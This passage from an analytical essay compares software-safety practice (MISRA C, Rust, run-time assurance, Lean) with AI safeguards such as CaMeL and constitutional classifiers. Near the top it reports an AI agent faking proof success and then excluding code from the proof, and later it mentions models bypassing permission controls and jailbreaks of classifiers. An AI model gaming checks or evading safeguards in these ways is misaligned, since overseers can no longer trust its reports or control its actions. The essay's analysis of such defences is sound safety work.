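A rule is much easier to enforce if a tool can check it. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing a safe, secure system* compares MISRA C with CERT C, a set of secure-coding rules. Where MISRA C forbids a risky construction, CERT C may tell the programmer to "be aware" of it, which no tool can check. Some of MISRA's early advice was also vague. In 1994 it said only that developers should provide for "appropriate run-time checking". By 2004 this had become a requirement to use at least one of three named methods (EE Journal, 2008).

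Checkable rules still need people to judge the exceptions. When one of Philipp's agents could not complete a proof, it told the prover to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began excluding code from the proof. Banning all exclusions would not have worked, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside SPARK. MISRA's deviations can be misused in the same way, so a reviewer has to be able to reject them.

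Somebody also needs the power to block the product. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the authorities certify it, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to prepare the evidence. A carmaker can similarly refuse a supplier's part, but Barr found that Toyota had not enforced its coding standard with its software suppliers.

Finally, the products change slowly. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, which gives its maker a long time to recover the cost of compliance. C changes slowly too, and MISRA revised its C rules only twice in their first 15 years, so toolmakers and assessors had time to learn them. Developers of frontier models, however, replace their products within months, so even a modest delay for approval could use up much of the time when a new model is most valuable.

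## Why Rust spread without a legal mandate

Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects programs that contain certain memory errors. Its first stable version appeared in 2015. No law requires companies to use it, and few of its users have to satisfy an assessor the way aircraft makers do. Yet Google, Microsoft and the developers of Linux have adopted it to some extent. Their adoption is an encouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that AI developers will voluntarily accept a restricted design.

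### Errors the compiler rejects

In C, a program can keep the address of memory it has freed. Reading or writing at that address later is an error called a use-after-free. Related errors are freeing the same memory twice and going past the end of an array. A memory-safe language prevents such errors, which attackers can use to read or change data elsewhere in the program. Heartbleed, a memory flaw discovered in 2014, let thieves take millions of hospital patient records, according to Bloomberg's *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (2025).

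This C code can cause a use-after-free:

```c
int *first = &readings[0];                       /* address of the first reading */
readings = realloc(readings, 4 * sizeof(int));   /* makes room for a fourth */
printf("%d\n", *first);                          /* may read freed memory */
```

If the array has no room to grow in place, `realloc` copies it elsewhere and frees the old memory, but `first` still holds the old address. The code compiles, and it works whenever the array has room, so tests can easily miss the bug.

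The Rust version doesn't compile:

```rust
let mut readings = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &readings[0];     // borrows from readings
readings.push(40);            // error: first still needs the old list
println!("{}", first);
```

Every value in Rust has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory automatically when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. Here the variable `readings` owns the list, and `first` is a reference into it. At any moment the compiler allows either any number of references that only read a value or a single one that can change it. Because `push` changes the list while `first` is still in use, the compiler reports an error. Printing `first` before the `push` would fix the program.

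These checks happen before the program runs, so they don't slow it down. Rust checks some other things at run time, such as whether a position typed in by a user lies inside an array. If the position is outside the array, the program stops, or "panics", instead of overwriting other data. The compile-time rules reject some correct programs, and they make structures whose parts point at each other awkward to write. But programmers don't have to write a specification, as they do for SPARK's stronger proofs, because memory safety means the same thing in every program.

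Some code has to do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware or calling a C library. Programmers put this code in a block labeled `unsafe`, which reviewers can search for. The block permits a few extra operations and leaves the other checks on. The blog Scattered Thoughts compares these blocks to new axioms, which the compiler accepts without proof while it verifies that the rest of the program combines them correctly. The same post expresses doubt that a tool could add comparable safety to the language Zig afterward, because programmers have to design libraries with the proof system in mind. A similar argument supports analyzable architectures over post-hoc interpretability.

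The guarantee fails if an axiom is false. In December 2025 the Linux developers assigned the first CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws, to Rust code in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68260 kernel* (2025) shows that the code relied on a programmer's written promise about which lists an item could be in, but timing between threads could still break the list. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2025), a senior kernel developer, noted that the flaw only caused a crash and that the kernel's C code had received 159 CVEs the same day. Those counts can't be used to compare the languages, because nearly all of the kernel is written in C.

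### What Google measured in Android

The most detailed evidence comes from Google, which introduced Rust into Android as an alternative to C and C++ for new code and left most of the old code alone. Its developers added very little Rust from 2020 to 2022, but in the first three quarters of 2025 they added slightly more Rust than C++, after subtracting deletions. Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports that in 2025 such flaws made up less than 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

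Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 historically for C and C++. The flaw was in an `unsafe` part of an image decoder, and Google fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would also have stopped attackers from exploiting it, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with pages that crash the program if it accesses them. About 4 percent of the Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks.

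A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain. The upper end of a standard 95 percent interval for a single event is about 5.6 events, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still some 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. Google's comparison of new Rust code with historical data is a bigger problem, because people have had less time to find flaws in the new code and testing has improved over the years. These differences might explain a factor of ten, but hardly a factor of a thousand.

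Google's Vander Stoep also compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions and spent 25 percent less time in review than the C++ changes. Developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes.

These smaller differences could more easily have causes other than Rust. Google measured its own project, and nobody assigned the languages at random. A team that starts a self-contained component in Rust may have an easier job than one that modifies tangled, ten-year-old C++. Still, the results make it unlikely that Rust slowed Android's developers down much, and a company deciding whether to adopt Rust would care about that as much as about security.

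### Slow adoption elsewhere

Linux shows how long adoption can take even with strong supporters. In 2019, two developers argued for Rust on security grounds, attributing about two-thirds of kernel vulnerabilities to memory errors. The kernel gained experimental Rust support in 2022. By April 2025 it still had only about 25,000 lines of Rust, compared with 34 million of C, according to Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'*.

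Some maintainers did not want to look after code in two languages. In one dispute reported by the Linux news site LWN, Rust developers promised to maintain their own code, but a critic replied that a Rust build problem had already delayed other work. In December 2025 the maintainers ended the experiment, and Ojeda wrote in the patch recording the decision that "Rust is here to stay" (*rust*, 2025). Many parts of the kernel still lack the connecting code that a Rust driver needs (Leemhuis, *Linux Kernel*). The kernel also depends on Rust features that the language's developers have not yet made stable.

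At Microsoft, the push to use Rust came partly from management. Techzine's *Microsoft engineer says Windows isn't being rewritten to Rust with AI* reports that Mark Russinovich, technology chief of Microsoft's cloud business, banned new projects in C and C++, and that in 2023 the company announced Rust rewrites of parts of the Windows kernel. Programmers there had little choice about using Rust. But a later job posting about eliminating all of Microsoft's C and C++ by 2030 turned out to describe a research project, according to Windows Central.

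How much a project gains from Rust depends on what kinds of bugs it has. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used C program for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, counts 81 vulnerabilities that the project confirmed in 2026 and estimates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14, or 17 percent. Memory safety was a much larger problem in Bun, a program for running JavaScript that its developers wrote mostly in Zig. According to an analysis quoted in *TWiR quote of the week*, on the Rust users' forum, 108 of Bun's last 150 accepted changes were related to memory safety, and 75 dealt with code that would not have compiled under rules like Rust's.

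The two counts measure different things, but they explain why Stenberg sees no reason to switch and Bun's developers saw one. Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, blames the Bun team, whose code he describes as "hacks on top of hacks" in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). If Kelley is right, restrictions help most when a team makes many mistakes, and such a team still has good reason to adopt them.

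### Cheap translation in 2026

Until recently, replacing old code took a company years of skilled work. In 2026 AI agents greatly reduced that work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at a time. Jarred Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. The new version passed all of Bun's tests before the team adopted it, but 19 new faults surfaced later. One arose because necessary code was inside a type of check that Rust leaves out of the finished program.

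| Project | Original code | Cost of AI use | Speed of the Rust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,000 lines of Zig | About $165,000 | 2 to 5% faster |
| Six language interpreters | 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C each | $460 to $1,780 each | Most took 28 to 51% longer |
| A copy of curl | 185,000 lines of C | $8,600 | Not given |

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes using an AI system to translate interpreters. The translations passed every test available to the system, but only 62 to 92 percent of tests that were not available to it. Translation also removed known memory flaws that the researchers had reintroduced into one interpreter. Google used AI to translate a small image library without losing speed, though *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (InfoQ,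 2026) reports that the project still needed human oversight.

Stenberg is unimpressed by the copies of curl, which curl's own developers had no part in making. One copy took about three weeks, and it still has more than 200 bugs that the curl project fixed in that time. Easy translation doesn't provide people to maintain the result. The translated program can also still have other kinds of security bugs. An AI-assisted search of Rust code in August 2026 produced 63 confirmed findings, and Openwall (2026) concludes that Rust removes many memory-safety bugs but not security bugs in general.

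### How voluntary it was

Governments have repeatedly recommended memory-safe languages. In December 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in four other countries published *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, which urged software makers to plan a move away from unsafe languages. Under later US guidance, described in TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, manufacturers with products in unsafe languages were expected to have a plan by January 1, 2026, and to be able to show "reasonable effort" in following it. CISA and the National Security Agency published another joint guide in June 2025.

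All of this was advice about memory safety in general, not Rust specifically, and the agency's list of suitable languages includes Python and Java. Google and the Linux developers had started using Rust before the 2023 document appeared, so it can't explain their decision, though it may have influenced companies that adopted Rust later.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but it came too late to account for Rust's early spread. It entered into force in December 2024, and most of its requirements apply only from December 2027. The act requires manufacturers to secure products with digital components in proportion to the risks and to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act doesn't prescribe a programming language, but it makes memory flaws more expensive for manufacturers.

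The US defense research agency DARPA also funds the TRACTOR program to translate C into Rust. *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the US think tank IFP, proposes spending $100 million of public money to translate important open-source libraries. IFP argues that "market forces alone cannot solve this problem", because a handful of volunteers may maintain a library on which thousands of companies depend. Rust spread without a legal mandate mostly where the organization that paid for the change also benefited from it.

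### Low cost at run time

Most of Rust's restrictions no longer affect a program once the compiler has checked it. Developers have to learn the rules and organize their code to fit them, but the customer gets a program about as fast as one written without them. The AI-translated interpreters were slower than the C originals, but for most of them the typical slowdown was between 28 and 51 percent.

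An analyzable network's restriction still applies when the model is in use, so it affects the processing of every token a customer sends. ParityTransformers run only modestly slower than dense models but take many times as much compute to train, and weight-sparse transformers need far more compute for both training and use. Steerling-8B's concept layer may add little compute, but it also explains much less.

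Certified training is closer to Rust in one respect, because the finished image classifier runs as fast as an ordinary network of the same design, but it is less accurate. A real counterpart to Rust would restrict the network during training and leave it both fast and capable, and nobody has shown that for a large language model. Developers used to get readable reasoning without giving up speed or capability, but that is less true now that shorter or hidden reasoning saves money.

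### Adoption in small steps

Rust and C code can call each other, so Google could write one new Android component in Rust, evaluate the result, and then write another. Each component was free of many faults it might otherwise have contained, whatever language the rest of the system used.

A network's layers train together, so a developer can't replace them one at a time as easily. Guide Labs put a readable layer on top of a dense network, but the layers below remain as hard to understand as before. Connecting a weight-sparse model to a dense one with bridges is a more promising way to start small, but Gao and colleagues have so far tried the bridges only on very simple behaviors.

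AI developers have one advantage over software companies because they regularly train new models and don't have to preserve 34 million lines of old code. But every frontier run is a large commitment, and tests on small models may not reveal how large the penalty will be.

AI translation doesn't remove this obstacle yet. Anthropic (2026) attributes AI translation's success with code partly to the old program, which serves as a detailed specification, and to tests that can be used to check the new one. A dense model could also serve as a specification, but no set of tests covers everything a general-purpose model should do. Its replacement could therefore fail in untested cases, as did the interpreters that failed up to 38 percent of unseen tests. For now, the architecture of a frontier model doesn't meet this condition, although a developer could add an analyzable component alongside the model.

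### Benefits to the company that pays

Google writes Android, reviews changes to it and fixes its bugs, so it recovers some of what it spends on Rust when Rust reduces that work. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* lists fixing and testing memory bugs as a direct cost. Bun's developers were spending much of their time fixing such bugs.

Nobody knows whether an analyzable architecture would save its developer money in this way. Engineers might find the cause of a bad answer sooner, or need fewer attempts to correct it, but no published study seems to have tested this. One related result is discouraging. In the experiment by Mack and colleagues with altered training documents, autoencoders added afterward did about as well as built-in features. To match Google's evidence, researchers could give two teams the same faults to diagnose, with one team working on a restricted model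 and the other on a dense model of equal capability, and measure how long each took.

Developers already benefit from readable reasoning because they use it to investigate their own models. But much of the damage a model does can fall on other people, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on analysis than the public would want, much as the users of a volunteer-run software library leave its security to the volunteer.

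### A fault that people can see and count

Memory errors have a definition, tools can detect many of them, and engineers can usually trace a crash or a break-in to the line that caused it. Stenberg could therefore estimate that 14 of 81 vulnerabilities would probably not have happened in Rust. Across large C and C++ projects, the usual estimate is around 70 percent, which gives engineers a strong argument for Rust when they talk to managers.

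AI failures can be just as visible and costly, but their causes are much harder to establish. Estimating what share of them an interpretable design would have prevented requires knowing why the models behaved as they did, which is so difficult because the models aren't interpretable. There is also no single property, comparable to memory safety in Rust, that every language model ought to have and that a design could guarantee. After an incident, a developer can retrain the model or add a filter, which costs less than a new architecture and may seem to solve the problem.

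This condition is therefore not met at present, but it could be met for a particular kind of failure. For example, models that read web pages sometimes follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text. If researchers found a design that ruled this out, developers could count how many of their past incidents it would have stopped.

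## Checking outputs instead of constraining the model

Instead of building an analyzable architecture, a developer can leave the network as it is and add a wrapper, a separate component that checks or limits what the model receives, outputs or does. A filter added after an incident is one example. The network can stay as hard to analyze as before, because people only have to trust the wrapper.

Checking a model's outputs can save a lot of work, because an answer is often far easier to check than to find. Take the problem of finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Trying the primes in order turns up 89 on the 24th attempt, and the other number is 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication, whether it came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a neural network.

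But a check covers only one answer at a time, whereas a proof about a network establishes in advance that every output in some range will be acceptable. A checker may reject an answer just when somebody needs one, so a wrapper for an aircraft also needs a safe fallback.

### Backup controllers

Control engineers call this approach run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common form, the Simplex architecture. A complex, unverified controller proposes a command, and a monitor checks whether the machine is about to leave a safe region. If it is, a switch hands control to a simple backup. Engineers verify the backup, the switch and its logic, so the complex controller can be a neural network or even a human pilot. Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground, uses a fixed roll-and-pull maneuver as its backup.

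*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula. In words, it is

command used = the proposed command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise the backup command.

Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 20 meters per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 meters per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop, so a state is safe if the car is at least 40 meters from the wall at that speed. The monitor checks every half second. At 52 meters from the wall, the controller proposes to hold the speed. That would leave 42 meters, so the monitor allows it. Half a second later, the controller proposes to hold the speed again. That would leave only 32 meters, so the backup takes over and brakes, and the car stops 2 meters from the wall.

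The monitor's calculation takes the same time however large the controller is, but it relies on a model of the car. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 meters per second every second, the car hits the wall at 8 meters per second, even though the switching logic is correct. Engineers can assume weaker brakes, but then the backup will often interrupt the controller when it is driving safely. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites an earlier design that reduces these interruptions by passing some information from the safe controller to the complex one. The paper also extends the approach to perception, since a monitor can't protect a car from a wall that the car's sensors have missed.

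A backup that engineers can verify in advance may also be too crude for the job. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed that checks during operation can replace that advance proof (*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, 2021). In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The proof required no information about the networks' internals.

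### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has an even stronger checker. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write theorems and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed logical rules. Here is a complete example:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) (ha : a % 2 = 0) (hb : b % 2 = 0) :
    (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by omega
```

Everything before `:=` states the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. `omega` is a program that searches for a proof. A bug in `omega` can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks every proof `omega` produces. An AI model can replace `omega`, and the kernel will check its proofs in the same way.

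OpenAI used Lean in this way for a well-known problem about polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges between the two corners that are farthest apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that the diameter never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube, for example, has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010, but his example exceeded the limit by only about 5 percent. Mathematicians still wanted to know whether the diameter always stays below some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that it doesn't.

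Huiberts, a researcher in optimization, wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the Lean certificate was reason enough to believe the result without looking at the proof. Kalai (2026), who led an open online collaboration on the question in 2010, also welcomed the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not named the model or disclosed its instructions, its computing time or how much people steered it. Mathematicians didn't need that information, or an explanation of the model's weights, to accept the result. They also couldn't have checked an example by hand, because the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, according to an AI model that Huiberts consulted.

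Somebody still has to write the statement and proof in Lean. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog from October, notes that only some of OpenAI's results had Lean versions and repeats the company's warning that some of the others "could have issues". People also have to read the formal statement to see what Lean has accepted, as Popular AI (2026) stresses in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

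One example is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which implies that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted OpenAI's proof that one exception exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also claims in its six papers that infinitely many exceptions exist, but the accepted proof covers only one.

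The same method works for programs. Philipp's AI agents wrote code that passed tens of thousands of proof obligations in SPARK, and nobody had to analyze the agents. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The success rate was 82 percent in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 percent in Lean. Newer models probably do better. Even a rate of 27 percent can be useful, because the checker discards the failures. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a program would take about four attempts on average. However, a wrong program can still pass if the specification is careless. For example, if a sorting program only has to return a list in ascending order, one that always returns an empty list will pass.

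### Restricting what an agent can write or do

A developer can also block invalid output while the model is producing it, a method called constrained decoding. Before the model chooses each token, a small program sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the required format. Suppose an answer has to be "yes" or "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, "no" 0.1 and "perhaps" 0.6. With "perhaps" ruled out, the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The check takes little computing time and guarantees the format, but it can make the answer worse, as it does here if "perhaps" was right.

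Format matters less once a model can send email or move money. Google DeepMind's CaMeL protects such an agent from hidden instructions by keeping the web pages and messages it reads away from the model that decides what to do. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. For a request to send Dana the budget at the address in the meeting notes, the program might be:

```python
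notes = read_file("meeting_notes.txt")
address = extract(notes, "Dana's email address")
send_email(to=address, attachment="budget.pdf")
```

A separate model with no tool access carries out `extract`. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks every action against a policy. Instructions hidden in the notes can't add a fourth line to the program. They could still supply a false address. But the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes, so the policy can require the user to confirm it.

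*AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for such defenses, has 97 user tasks and 70 tools. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report that agents with CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for agents without it. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens on a typical task. Its guarantee comes from the interpreter and the policy, so a developer can switch to a better planning model without losing it. CaMeL therefore uses ordinary networks to provide something close to the guarantee against hidden instructions that would make an analyzable architecture easier to sell.

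CaMeL works poorly when the plan has to depend on what the agent finds, as when a user asks it to do whatever an email requests. Even simple plans need preparation, because the planning model writes the code that processes a tool's output before seeing that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the method to groups of agents. To make the agents reasonably useful, the researchers had to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance. They consider this a modest, one-time job.

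Looser permission systems are easier to use but also easier to get around. Any permission system blocks only the routes its designers thought of. Many agents can run commands on a computer, and they ask for approval before risky ones or let a classifier decide whether to allow them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's model sometimes bypassed both kinds of control in tests.

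### Classifiers

Nobody has a formula for dangerous advice, so chatbot developers train classifiers to recognize it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic that blocks help with chemical, biological and other weapons. The researchers started with written rules that permitted some content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbade other content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model generated training examples from these rules. One classifier then checked each request, and another scored the answer as the main model wrote it, stopping the answer if the score rose too high.

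This version blocked over 95 percent of attempts to bypass the safeguards in an automated test, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic noted that the increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute required in stages. In the table, 100 is the compute used by the earlier design, which they rebuilt for comparison.

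| System | Computing cost | Requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

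Most of the final saving comes from the probe, which reads activations that the main model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total overhead of roughly 1 percent for the new system. For a company that spends $10 billion a year serving its model, that is $100 million, compared with almost $2.4 billion for the first version. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 percent with the original system to 0.05 percent. Compared with the rebuilt system's 0.073 percent, the drop is about a third.

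The evidence for better protection is also weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time.

### When a classifier covers whole subjects

These low refusal rates are for a narrow set of weapons-related questions. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it also had to prevent the model's use for cyberattacks and risky biological research. Its classifiers sent suspicious requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, but nearly all the time for some users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because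 waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An August update cut these interventions by about 85 percent, but professional biology research still went to a weaker model.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organizations also could not fully evaluate Fable 5, and that the weaker model replaced it on all of one benchmark, ProgramBench. A classifier can therefore make it harder to find out what the model behind it can do.

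The safeguards also failed soon after the launch. A technique for bypassing them prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic could restore the product within weeks because it only had to replace the safeguards around the model, whereas fixing a fault in the architecture would have required training a new model.

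Better models can also require stricter wrappers. Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, so some harmless requests stayed blocked. Even so, a more precise classifier reduced false alarms.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend the approach from single outputs to an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee might be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

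In the car example, the braking formula is the world model, the specification is that the car must not hit the wall, and the verifier compares two distances. For a frontier model, the world model would have to cover every effect that matters to the specification. It can leave out other details, and where the effects are uncertain it should, if feasible, allow for more outcomes than can really happen.

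Critics doubt that anyone can build such a world model for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 forum post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about the physical world. In Dickson's view, the most worrying threats are too complex to model, and nobody can measure the world precisely enough to supply the starting data. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the world model leaves out something important. Then

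chance of disaster ≤ 0.01 + 0.000001,

and the overall guarantee is hardly better than 1 percent.

In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe to use. Errors can also enter when a system observes its surroundings, remembers them or acts on its plans. An average score may hide the rare mistakes that a planner would act on.

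*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning world models that tools can analyze. An agent would improve its world model's predictions while building a simpler symbolic version of the model for verification, and would measure how far the two differ. If this worked, the AI that proposes actions could remain an ordinary dense network. But the world model would have to be analyzable, and accurate about everything the specification covers. So the proposal moves the need for analyzability to another component, where it could be just as hard to achieve. It is most promising where the physics is known and failure is clearly defined, such as in a power plant or a robot's workspace.

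### What a wrapper misses

All these methods need a criterion that a checker can apply. Lean has an exact one, while a classifier only approximates one from examples. This difference matters more when a capable system can try repeatedly. If a classifier misses one harmful attempt in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 such attempts gets through. Lean would reject all 1,000 attempts to prove a false theorem unless its kernel had a bug.

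Much of what customers want from a language model can't be checked against an exact criterion. A company can check that the figures in a model's financial report add up, but it is harder to check that the model's advice serves the client. Asking another language model to judge the advice may help, but then people have to trust that model too.

Steps that are acceptable individually can also add up to harm. If a bank's wrapper blocks any payment over $1,000, an agent can make 50 payments of $900 and move $45,000. The bank can add a daily limit, but somebody has to think of it first, and the wrapper has to keep a record of earlier payments. Keeping records for longer takes more storage and reduces privacy. Anthropic, for example, began keeping data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Business customers objected, partly because of the loss of privacy,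 and the company then developed a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls.

A wrapper can't detect intentions either. Two models may write the same harmless program, although one of them would insert a security flaw if it concluded that nobody was checking. The wrapper has to accept both programs. This matters a great deal if a company wants to give a model broad access because it has behaved well so far, but not if the check covers everything that could go wrong, as it does for a Lean proof of the right theorem. A model's written reasoning may offer some evidence about its intentions, but models now reveal less of that reasoning.

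### Competition for analyzable models, or time to build them

Where a good criterion exists, wrappers considerably weaken the commercial case for analyzable architectures. A wrapper can block questions about weapons with about 1 percent more computation, while a ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as much computation to train. Developers can also improve a wrapper without changing the main model, which is how Anthropic cut the overhead from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent in a year.

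Wrappers also let a company sell one model in several forms, whereas a restriction in the architecture would apply to every customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is for the general public and has strong safeguards, while organizations can apply for approval to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research.

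The probe is also awkward for supporters of analyzable designs because it builds on interpretability research but works on an ordinary dense model. A probe can't show whether the model uses the information it detects, but Anthropic can still block dangerous requests if certain activations reliably accompany them.

Wrappers could still give researchers more time to work on analyzable models by limiting the damage that today's models do. So far, however, Anthropic has also used them to release a powerful model sooner. It says so openly, and its customers benefit, but an earlier release leaves less time to understand the model before millions of people depend on it. The extra time from wrappers helps only if somebody uses it to work on the problems they leave open, and a developer has less reason to fund that work once the visible problems have gone away.

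The wrapper may be a better place to start using analyzable models, much as aircraft engineers verify only the simple backup. The checking model has a narrow task and doesn't have to compete with frontier models. A ParityTransformer would be 22 percent slower, so if the classifiers add 1 percent to the cost of running a model, replacing them with ParityTransformers would raise that to about 1.2 percent. The developer would also have to pay for the extra training, but only for a small model. Anthropic's present classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a general language model, and nobody has yet shown that an analyzable model can do its job as well.

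## Proposals to require interpretable or verifiable models by law

Developers who can limit harm with a cheap wrapper have little commercial reason to build analyzable models, but a legislature could require them to. A law can require a developer to publish information, explain individual decisions, pass a test, or build the model in a certain way. Only the last of these would directly require an analyzable architecture, though a rule about explanations or tests could have the same effect if only analyzable models could satisfy it.

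### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The rule, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, bars lenders from merely telling applicants that they "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". But a lender can name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

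The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who barely passed. Suppose the pass mark is 100:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Income | 35 | 32 | None |
| Total | 85 | 102 | |

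The main reason is length of residence. We can identify it because the score is a sum, so each factor has its own points. In a neural network the factors can interact, and then two reasonable methods may disagree about the main reason. Suppose a model multiplies income by credit history, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant with 0.5 for income and 0.6 for history scores 0.30. One method adds 0.1 to each factor in turn. This raises the score to 0.36 for income but only 0.35 for history, so income looks like the bigger problem. Another method replaces each factor in turn with the typical value for successful applicants, say 0.8 for income and 1 for history. This raises the score to 0.48 for income and 0.50 for history, so history looks like the bigger problem. TIME reported in 2023 that explanation tools for loan decisions often contradict each other.

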